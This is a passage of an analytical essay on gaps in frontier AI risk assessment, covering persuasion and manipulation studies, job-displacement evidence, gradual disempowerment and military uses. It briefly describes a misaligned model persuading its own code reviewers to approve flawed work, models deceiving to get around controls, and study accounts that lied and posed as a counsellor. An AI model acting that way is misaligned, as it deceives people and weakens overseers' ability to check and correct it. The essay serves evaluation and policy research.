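But outsiders can't build every test, because they usually don't have access to unreleased models, versions that don't refuse requests, or records of how people use a product. The loop is most likely to persist when a good test requires something only the developer has. If a company cites the lack of a test in such a case, the test is missing partly because the company chose not to build it.

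### How to break the loop

A company could start by treating missing tests as a reason to do more research. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, a forum post, does this by rating existing tests for each risk out of ten, then multiplying the shortfall from ten by the risk's expected severity. Weapons of mass destruction have an expected severity of 22.5, but existing tests score 8, so the need for a new test is 22.5 × 2 = 45. Power concentration has a lower expected severity, 13, but the post calls it "Unassessable" and gives existing tests 0, so the need is 13 × 10 = 130.

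The scores are subjective, and the formula doesn't account for whether anyone could build a good test. People can introduce measurability bias while trying to correct it. For example, the post suggests measuring power concentration by counting the companies that make the best models, which would be easy but would reveal very little about whether someone inside one of those companies was planning a coup.

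OpenAI's Research Categories are a more formal way to deal with immature domains, but they would work better with deadlines. For each domain, OpenAI could name the person responsible, set a date for a first usable test, and commit to announcing on that date whether it will track the domain. Without a deadline, a domain can remain under research for years while models improve.

Public money could pay for some of this research. Vanschoren recommends public funding for new safety tests, shared infrastructure, and expert groups that would regularly update the tests and retire old ones. To limit costs, all general-purpose models would get a cheap initial screening, and only the more capable ones or those meant for high-risk uses would get more thorough tests. The screening would include simulated conversations to look for signs of manipulation and loss of control. This would give immature domains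 some attention, but the tests may be weak, so developers shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

Where no good test exists, companies can ask experts for their judgement. Expert estimates are less reliable than a good measurement, but researchers can check how reliable they are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial. A company could do the same whenever a slow study is under way, then give more weight to the people who predicted well. Checking expert judgement is harder for power concentration or the collapse of democratic institutions, because few studies will show who was right.

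Incident data are more useful for common harms than for rare ones. A developer can count complaints about sexual images or fraud and see whether a change to its model reduces them. For rare catastrophes, the first recorded incident could come too late, so near misses matter more. OpenAI built new tests from failures it saw while using a long-running model internally, and other companies could learn from those failures if OpenAI shared the details. Incident data can also mislead, because people report only the harms they notice, and they may not notice that a model has subtly manipulated them.

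The easiest remedy is for a company to say which domains it has not assessed. Only 34% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify the risks they leave out. A safety report could list every domain the company considered and state whether it had tested the model, relied on expert judgement or done neither. For each domain it had not assessed, the company would explain whether it thought the risk was small or lacked a good test. An entry such as "We have not assessed whether this model could help a small group seize power, because we have no reliable test" would be far more useful to regulators and outside researchers than a general disclaimer that "no evaluation is complete", because it would show them where to start.

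## Whether persuasion and manipulation belong on the list

Researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness fairly directly by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to it. Companies still disagree about whether to assess it. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023, dropped it in April 2025 and partly brought it back in 2026, while Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. They disagree mainly about what a developer can learn before release, because a model that changes survey answers may not be able to change an election or an official's decision.

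### How OpenAI tested persuasion and why it stopped

One of OpenAI's tests was based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Models wrote arguments like those on the forum, and contractors rated them. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 as "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed it to release a model.

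The contractors judged how persuasive an argument looked, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers in Zurich ran a more realistic but ethically dubious test by secretly posting a model's replies on the forum itself. Linch reports that the accounts they used ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles aren't strictly comparable, but a real manipulator would lie too, so OpenAI's test may well have underestimated how persuasive the model could be.

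When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating misuse, and working towards labels that show where media came from. It also said that persuasion did not fit its five criteria for tracking a domain, without specifying which it failed. The most likely is severity, because a manipulated election need not cause deaths or economic damage on the scale OpenAI requires. Persuasion may also have failed on measurability, since a score for forum arguments is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster.

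Reactions to the decision were mixed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, who said it "ignores context" because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An unnamed safety researcher from outside the company thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the risk, which is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than the risk of a model helping with a chemical weapon.

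OpenAI's 2025 framework still covered some manipulation of particular people, but set no thresholds for it and left mass influence to other policies. One of its Research Categories, long-range autonomy, included tricking people where an attack requires it. Another, Undermining Safeguards, included a model using deception to get around the controls on it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's partial return

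Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later by setting a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. The company has since run tests in which people talk to its models. "Substantially" leaves a lot to judgement, but the company has at least committed to deciding whether each new model has reached the threshold.

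OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The EU code makes assessing these four risks compulsory, which is probably why OpenAI brought manipulation back. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation much as the code does, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

However, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three. For those, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability for each. For manipulation, it has no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI has therefore not promised to do anything in particular when a model reaches a given level of manipulative ability.

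### What makes a chatbot persuasive

By the time OpenAI dropped the category, researchers were already running much larger experiments than the ChangeMyView test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's.

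Conversations with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is somewhat reassuring about personalised propaganda, at least when the personal details are a person's age, politics and stated reasons for an opinion.

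The most persuasive set-ups also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

Assessing persuasion only in frontier models could miss persuasive systems built from smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same without using a frontier company's product, and so avoid the company's monitoring.

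It also means that developers who test a model with a simple prompt will underestimate how persuasive it can be. With the best combination of model, prompt and training, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 study didn't show how models compare with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, an AI or a human persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, and participants were not told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid preparation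 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The AI stopped outperforming them only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

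The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money, although the amounts were small.

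Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI's effect on donations had also become undetectable after about four and a half months.

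### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to change their mind. Few people ask a chatbot for that, so a more realistic worry might be an everyday assistant that quietly favours one side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

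Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation changed it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The covert chatbot could influence users only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss that with an assistant very often, so the small effect may reflect low exposure more than resistance to hidden arguments. A slant that affected every answer about the news could shift opinion more. Even a 1-point effect could matter if a company slanted its product's answers to hundreds of millions of users in the same direction before a close vote. But that danger comes from whoever controls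 the model, so an audit for hidden loyalties would address it better than a test of how persuasive the model can be.

### From a survey answer to an election

Other experiments have used real election campaigns. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes one in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris talked to likely Trump voters for about six minutes. It moved them 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland had effects of about 10 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so developers'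 choices affect persuasiveness too.

These results still don't show that a chatbot could change who wins. The earlier paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. The experiments measure only acceptance, because participants are paid to receive the message. Outside an experiment, an advertisement can reach voters by interrupting a football match, but a chatbot can persuade them only if they keep typing. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, calls getting people to engage with the bot a high bar (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

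Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot, and each conversation has the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The average change across all voters would be roughly 0.6 points on a scale of agreement immediately afterwards, and 0.1 points ten months later. Many people who move a few points would still vote the same way, and the other side could also use a chatbot. A campaign that reached undecided voters in a few close districts during the last week would do better, but it would still have to get them to talk to the chatbot.

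Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI could out-persuade the best humans, the effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but he finds no evidence of them. Linch similarly gives more weight to the lack of visible impact than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. He defines persuasion much more broadly than changing someone's mind in a chat, including building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to.

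The lack of visible effects is good evidence against a dramatic change so far, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Covert campaigns try not to be noticed, and the causes of an election result are hard to establish. Adoption also takes time. In October 2026, American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

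### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A high score in these experiments is not necessarily bad. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing this process by deceiving them. A doctor who convinces a patient to take a vaccine is persuading. Training a model to be unpersuasive would make it worse at this kind of persuasion as well as at propaganda.

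*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows how close persuasion and manipulation can be. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

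The safeguards worked fairly well, though. Models told to use only accurate information became much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect on people who had been misled. Before release, a developer can check whether a model refuses such requests and whether it sticks to the truth while arguing. These are much better targets for a test than persuasiveness alone.

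Simon's distinction is harder to apply to a model that is accurate but one-sided. Someone who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes can inspect very few of them, even if each comes with a reason. If the model has picked only the facts that favour its side, the reader may be as misled as by a lie. Evaluators could give independent experts the same transcript and ask whether the model left out anything a fair-minded person would want to know, but the experts would often disagree on political subjects.

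### Officials and a model's own overseers

The experiments are much less informative about manipulating important decision-makers, which the EU's code also covers. They measured average effects on paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a few minutes, while a finance minister has advisers, settled views and limited time for unknown correspondents. But a manipulator needs to succeed only once, and could spend weeks studying one target or pretending to be a trusted colleague. The finding that personal information hardly helps may not apply when the information is a minister's private correspondence.

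A model can reach its own overseers more easily than it can reach voters, who are hard to get to talk to a chatbot. A company's employees already read what its models write because they have to approve code, investigate warnings and decide whether a model is safe to release. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test for it. Their results suggest that a model could overwhelm a reviewer by making plausible claims faster than the reviewer could check them.

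A developer could test this directly by asking engineers to review code changes, some with a deliberate flaw, and having the model argue for approval in half of the cases. If reviewers approved many more flawed changes after reading the model's arguments, the company would have to change how it supervises the model. AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume, so a strict limit on the length of the model's explanations might help. The experiment would need dozens of the company's own engineers for a few days.

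### The EU taskforce's scenarios

Before evaluators can write tests like this one, they need a threat model for each kind of manipulation. European regulators and companies have started on these in the Signatory Taskforce, where the European Commission's AI Office meets companies that signed the code of practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that in March 2026 the taskforce considered how to define realistic scenarios in which AI could influence people harmfully, such as through chatbots, other applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. Developers would then simulate these scenarios when testing their models.

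The three channels need different tests. A chatbot test could resemble the experiments above, with a volunteer and a long conversation. For an application such as a companion app, evaluators would have to consider the effects of months of daily contact, which only the eight-week study measured. For mass-produced content, the quality of each post probably matters less than how many posts a model can write and whether platforms remove them.

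The taskforce was still at an early stage and had more work to do on how companies should apply the scenarios. OpenAI's framework, published two months later, still had no tiers for manipulation. In July the taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use of models could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This is closer to OpenAI's preferred approach, except that the information would add to testing rather than replace it.

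### What to test before release and what to monitor

OpenAI is largely right about mass influence. Whether a campaign succeeds depends on its reach, its targets and what its opponents do, and a developer can't observe these before release. After release, it can look for groups of accounts that produce the same political messages under different names, and share what it finds with social networks and other developers. A pre-release threshold based on persuasion scores would be hard to defend, because the best models already persuade people better than human experts do in text conversations, without any visible effect on elections.

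The case for testing is much stronger for deception and for influence over overseers. Both depend mainly on the model and on conditions the developer controls. Monitoring is also a poor safeguard against a model that can talk its monitors out of acting. A developer should test whether a model will lie to change someone's mind, including when jailbroken, and whether it can get reviewers to approve work they should reject. The developer could set a threshold on the second test, above which it would not let the model explain its work to the people who approve it.

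Studies with human participants are still useful for measuring trends, but the four experiments against human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026, which is too slow for most releases. Between such studies, developers could count the checkable claims a model makes in simulated debates and measure the share that are false. These measures are crude because they can't detect flattery or emotional pressure, but a sudden rise in either would be a good reason to start a new human study early.

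Neither tests nor monitoring by frontier developers would catch a propagandist with a small open model. Disclosure rules might help, depending on what people have to disclose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports better results from telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them. This warning reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues in the experiment. A law could require campaigns and companies to give the warning, although foreign intelligence services would presumably ignore it.

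## Whether economic disruption can be assessed in a model

A developer can measure how well its model writes legal briefs, but it can't tell from the score whether any lawyers will lose their jobs. Tests of persuasion have the same limit, because a chatbot that argues well about tax policy may not change an election.

One reason to assess economic disruption before release is that developers sell frontier models largely on their ability to do paid work, so if the models succeed, some people will probably lose their jobs. The harm could also be large. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put inequality and unemployment among the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe even with mitigations, but companies' frameworks leave this risk out.

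A company can write a threshold for replacing workers. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, refers to replacing the company's own researchers, though Anthropic set it because of the dangers of faster research, not because the researchers would lose their jobs.

The main objection to assessing economic disruption in a model is that the effect on workers depends much more on prices, adoption and policy than on any one model. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing channels: AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, or make workers more productive and so increase demand for them. Suppose AI lets each translator do twice as much work. Employers then need half as many translators for the same amount of text, so employment falls unless customers buy at least twice as much translation. Testing the model would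 not reveal how much they will buy.

### What existing measures of paid work cover

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do the tasks that make up professional jobs. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of the tasks are public. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best models matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. Scores had been rising roughly linearly, so the best models of late 2026 presumably do considerably better.

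A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and ends with a finished document or file, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate whether a model with human oversight could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than an expert alone. This estimate is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it assumes that someone is still employed to oversee the model.

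*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

The two papers came out in the same month, so a company could have cited the first to look impressive or the second to look harmless. Their results differ partly because many freelance projects involve video or three-dimensional models, and partly because a client rejects a project with one serious defect, however good the rest is. Agents have improved a lot since October 2025, so the 2.5% figure should not reassure anyone about current models.

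METR's task-length measure is easier to extrapolate, because if the length keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple in a year. But most of the tasks involve software, so the trend is weak evidence about accounting or nursing. The measure also counts tasks that an agent fails half the time, and an employer can't use an agent that unreliable unless someone can check its work cheaply.

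Usage data show what people do with a model. The Anthropic Economic Index matches Claude queries to the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US database of jobs. It also classifies each use as automating a task or helping a person do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses this distinction to separate jobs where AI mostly substitutes for people from jobs where it mostly complements them.

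The Anthropic Economic Index covers only one company's customers, and readers can't tell from a query what happened to anyone's job. Someone who asks Claude to draft a contract may be a lawyer saving an hour or a client who has decided not to hire a lawyer. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because the March 2025 release covered only consumer use, while later releases include use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Usage data for a new model are also unavailable until after its release.

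None of these four measures was designed to show when economic disruption becomes dangerous, and none has a score above which a developer should worry. Choosing such a score would require knowing how scores relate to employment.

### What happened to jobs by 2026

Labour-market studies examine the harm more directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, combines French hiring records with a survey of how firms use AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Canadian jobs that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. All three use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as their starting point or baseline.

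| Study | Period | Young workers | Employment overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | To June 2026 | Employment at ages 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew about 10% in the less exposed | No widespread job losses |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | To March 2026 | Permanent hires at ages 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed jobs and 7.5% in the least exposed | No significant difference at firms that use AI intensively |
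| Statistics Canada | To December 2025 | Main comparison covers all workers | Generally grew whatever the exposure |

The study's best-known result comes from its American data. Young workers' employment stood at 0.89 of its starting level in the more exposed jobs and 1.10 in the less exposed jobs. The ratio is 0.81, so employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

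The losses occurred mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they use it mostly to complement their own work. This is the best evidence so far that usage data can help predict which workers will have trouble.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The timing is also disputed. In an earlier analysis by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which accounted for firms' overall hiring, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. That timing is more consistent with an effect of AI than a decline beginning in late 2022, because few employers could have reorganised their work within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But such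 estimates have since proved sensitive to the choice of statistical method.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the French jobs most exposed to AI, which include translators, interpreters and journalists. But young people's contract endings also fell, by 23% in those jobs and 6% in the least exposed ones. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the fall in hiring could reflect a sluggish labour market rather than AI.

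A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada reports that since 2019 the estimated risk of unemployment has risen for workers in highly exposed occupations, mostly because people without a job have found it harder to get one. Layoffs and resignations in these occupations have stayed about as common as in others.

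Remote work is probably the most serious rival explanation. Jobs that AI can do at a computer can often be done from home, and managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires in four English-speaking economies. When they separated the two influences, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work and still found a gap, so the question remains open.

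If economists with millions of payroll records can't agree on how AI affected the economy over three and a half years, a developer is unlikely to predict the effects of one unreleased model in a few weeks.

### Why high scores have not yet meant large job losses

Adoption accounts for part of the difference. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms (Genre and Parpais, 2026), 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using it more, cited by 38% of firms, was a lack of use cases. Similarly, Statistics Canada figures in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* show that almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. However, Signal49's own research found that employers were more likely to cut junior roles.

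The record of older forecasts is another reason for caution. A decade ago, researchers estimated that 35% to 42% of the labour force was at high risk of automation. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, compared such forecasts with what happened in Canada and concluded that potential for automation rarely translates one-for-one into actual automation. However, those forecasts concerned much weaker technology, so they are poor evidence about systems that could take over most of a job instead of a few tasks within it.

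Normal turnover can also hide the early stages of disruption. Suppose an occupation employs a million people, 80,000 of whom leave each year. If AI reduces the number of workers employers need by 5% in a year, they hire 30,000 replacements instead of 80,000. Hiring falls by more than half, but nobody loses a job. If the need falls by 20% instead, employers stop hiring and dismiss 120,000 people.

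The same technology could cause either a few bad years for graduates or mass layoffs, depending on how quickly employers adopt it. The American pattern looks like slower adoption, because employment fell mainly through reduced hiring. Anyone watching only layoffs or total employment would notice the problem late.

The surveyed French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Genre and Parpais add that the firms do not expect to cut their prices significantly. This is a bad sign for workers, because lower prices are one of the main ways higher productivity creates demand for more work.

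### How losing work could mean losing influence

Ordinary unemployment seems to fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because governments can remedy much of it. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing human labour could have irreversible consequences.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. Companies need employees and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gives people bargaining power.

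AI could remove this dependence step by step. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and rivals have to follow or lose business. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to cater to ordinary customers. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to keep workers healthy, educated or content. States that live off oil revenue are a rough comparison. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch.

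Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying against limits on it, while the people who would object have less money and can no longer threaten to strike. By the time most people want to reverse course, they may lack the power to do so. Unlike a coup, this process can happen without anyone planning it, as long as companies and governments keep responding to ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues stress that it requires neither a hostile AI nor any single leap in capability.

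Chin maps a similar route, in which people lose economically viable jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this scenario and Kasirzadeh's, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for a fifth of all work, those people might have considerable bargaining power. Progress has shown little sign of stalling so far, but physical work could remain difficult for machines long after office work has become easy.

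A more basic objection is that people don't need to work to have political influence. Most pensioners have left the labour force, yet governments in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Citizens without jobs could vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. This would fail only if the influence of votes depends on voters' economic power. Pensioners' influence doesn't show whether it does, because they live in countries whose governments still need millions of workers, and there has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

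Well-aligned AI might also help people notice and resist the change. An assistant that serves its user's interests could explain a tax bill or organise a campaign. But an opposing company would have its own assistants, probably better ones, serving its interests.

The labour-market evidence does little to settle the argument. A shortfall among workers in their early twenties might be the first stage or an ordinary adjustment to new technology. The argument is plausible enough to justify collecting data on it, which Kulveit and colleagues recommend along with regulation and international coordination, but it is much too uncertain for a developer to attach a probability to a particular model.

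### Whether a release decision could help

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its new model will eliminate 200,000 customer service jobs within two years. It could refuse to release the model, but if a rival has a similar one, most of the jobs will disappear anyway. It could delay the release by three months, but that would also delay the losses by three months, which would help only if someone used the time to prepare.

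Safeguards would not work well either. Uses that replace workers and uses that help them involve the same requests, such as answering a customer's complaint, so a classifier cannot separate them the way it can separate requests for help with a virus from other biology requests.

It is also unclear who should decide whether to withhold the model. Withholding it would protect the 200,000 workers but deny cheaper services to everyone else. Governments regularly make such trade-offs through taxes, unemployment insurance and trade policy, and voters can remove them if they choose badly, but an AI company has no mandate from voters to do so. Chin similarly concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by guiding how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

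The case for acting at release is strongest when capabilities jump suddenly. If one developer were far ahead of its rivals, and its model could take over most of the work in many occupations at once, employers might shed staff much faster than normal turnover allows. A gradual release, starting with a limited number of customers, could give governments several extra months to respond. Ideally, the developer would set the pace together with a government.

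For most releases, then, an economic assessment has little chance of changing the developer's decision. It could still change what governments decide.

### Designs that could inform public policy

A developer could publish an automation forecast with each major release. For each of GDPval's 44 occupations, it might report the share of tasks the model completes to a professional standard, the cost per task including human checking, and a range for how many employers will adopt the model within two years. Economists could later compare the forecasts with payroll data to see which developers, if any, forecast well.

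Developers would have reasons to distort these forecasts upward, to attract customers who want to save on wages, and downward, to avoid political trouble. Outside forecasters should therefore produce their own estimates from the same test results. The first few forecasts would probably be poor, but they would still give governments something specific to check.

Early-warning indicators rely less on prediction. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the American study, announces monthly updates of its main results. Developers could add data on usage in each occupation and how much of it automates tasks. A government might decide in advance to review its training and benefits for an occupation if hiring of young people there falls 20% behind hiring in less exposed jobs for two quarters while automated use rises.

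Such a trigger would sometimes respond to remote work or high interest rates instead of AI. This matters less than it would for a release threshold, because a 23-year-old who can't find a first job needs much the same help whatever the cause. The government also doesn't have to establish which company's model was responsible.

Detecting gradual disempowerment would require slower-moving indicators, such as the share of national income going to workers and the share of tax revenue coming from wages. Statistical offices already have much of this information. A fall in both over several years would not prove the theory, but it would be a reason to change taxes and political funding rules while workers still had the influence to demand these changes.

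Developers could also report to labour ministries in confidence before a release. They often know months ahead which kinds of work a model has become good at and which large customers plan to use it. A ministry that combined reports from several companies would see more than any one company, which matters because workers face the combined effect of all the models on the market.

Ministries would need rules against leaks and insider trading for these reports, because early news that a model can run a call centre would move the share prices of outsourcing companies. They would also have to share some of the information abroad, since a report to the US government does little for call-centre workers in Manila who may lose their jobs to the same model.

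## Whether military uses and other weapons should be assessed

Governments are customers of AI companies, and they may use frontier models to plan wars or even fight them. Companies' safety frameworks barely cover military use because they treat weapons mainly as something that criminals and terrorists might build.

The table shows who assesses frontier models for dangers involving weapons, apart from the standard tests for known biological and chemical weapons. Companies don't always explain why they leave something out, so some of the reasons in the table are inferences.

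| Weapon or use | Who assesses it | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI as a research topic, Anthropic with a US government agency | Very severe, but the key knowledge is classified |
| High-yield explosives | No threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic | Bomb-makers don't need AI |
| Conventional arms and drones | None of the twelve company frameworks METR compared | States use them lawfully, and most need factories |
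| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces | The buyer decides how to use them |
| Military decision support | Armed forces and outside researchers | The danger comes from a government's own use |
| Weapons that do not yet exist | OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly within biology and chemistry | Nobody can describe the threat in advance |

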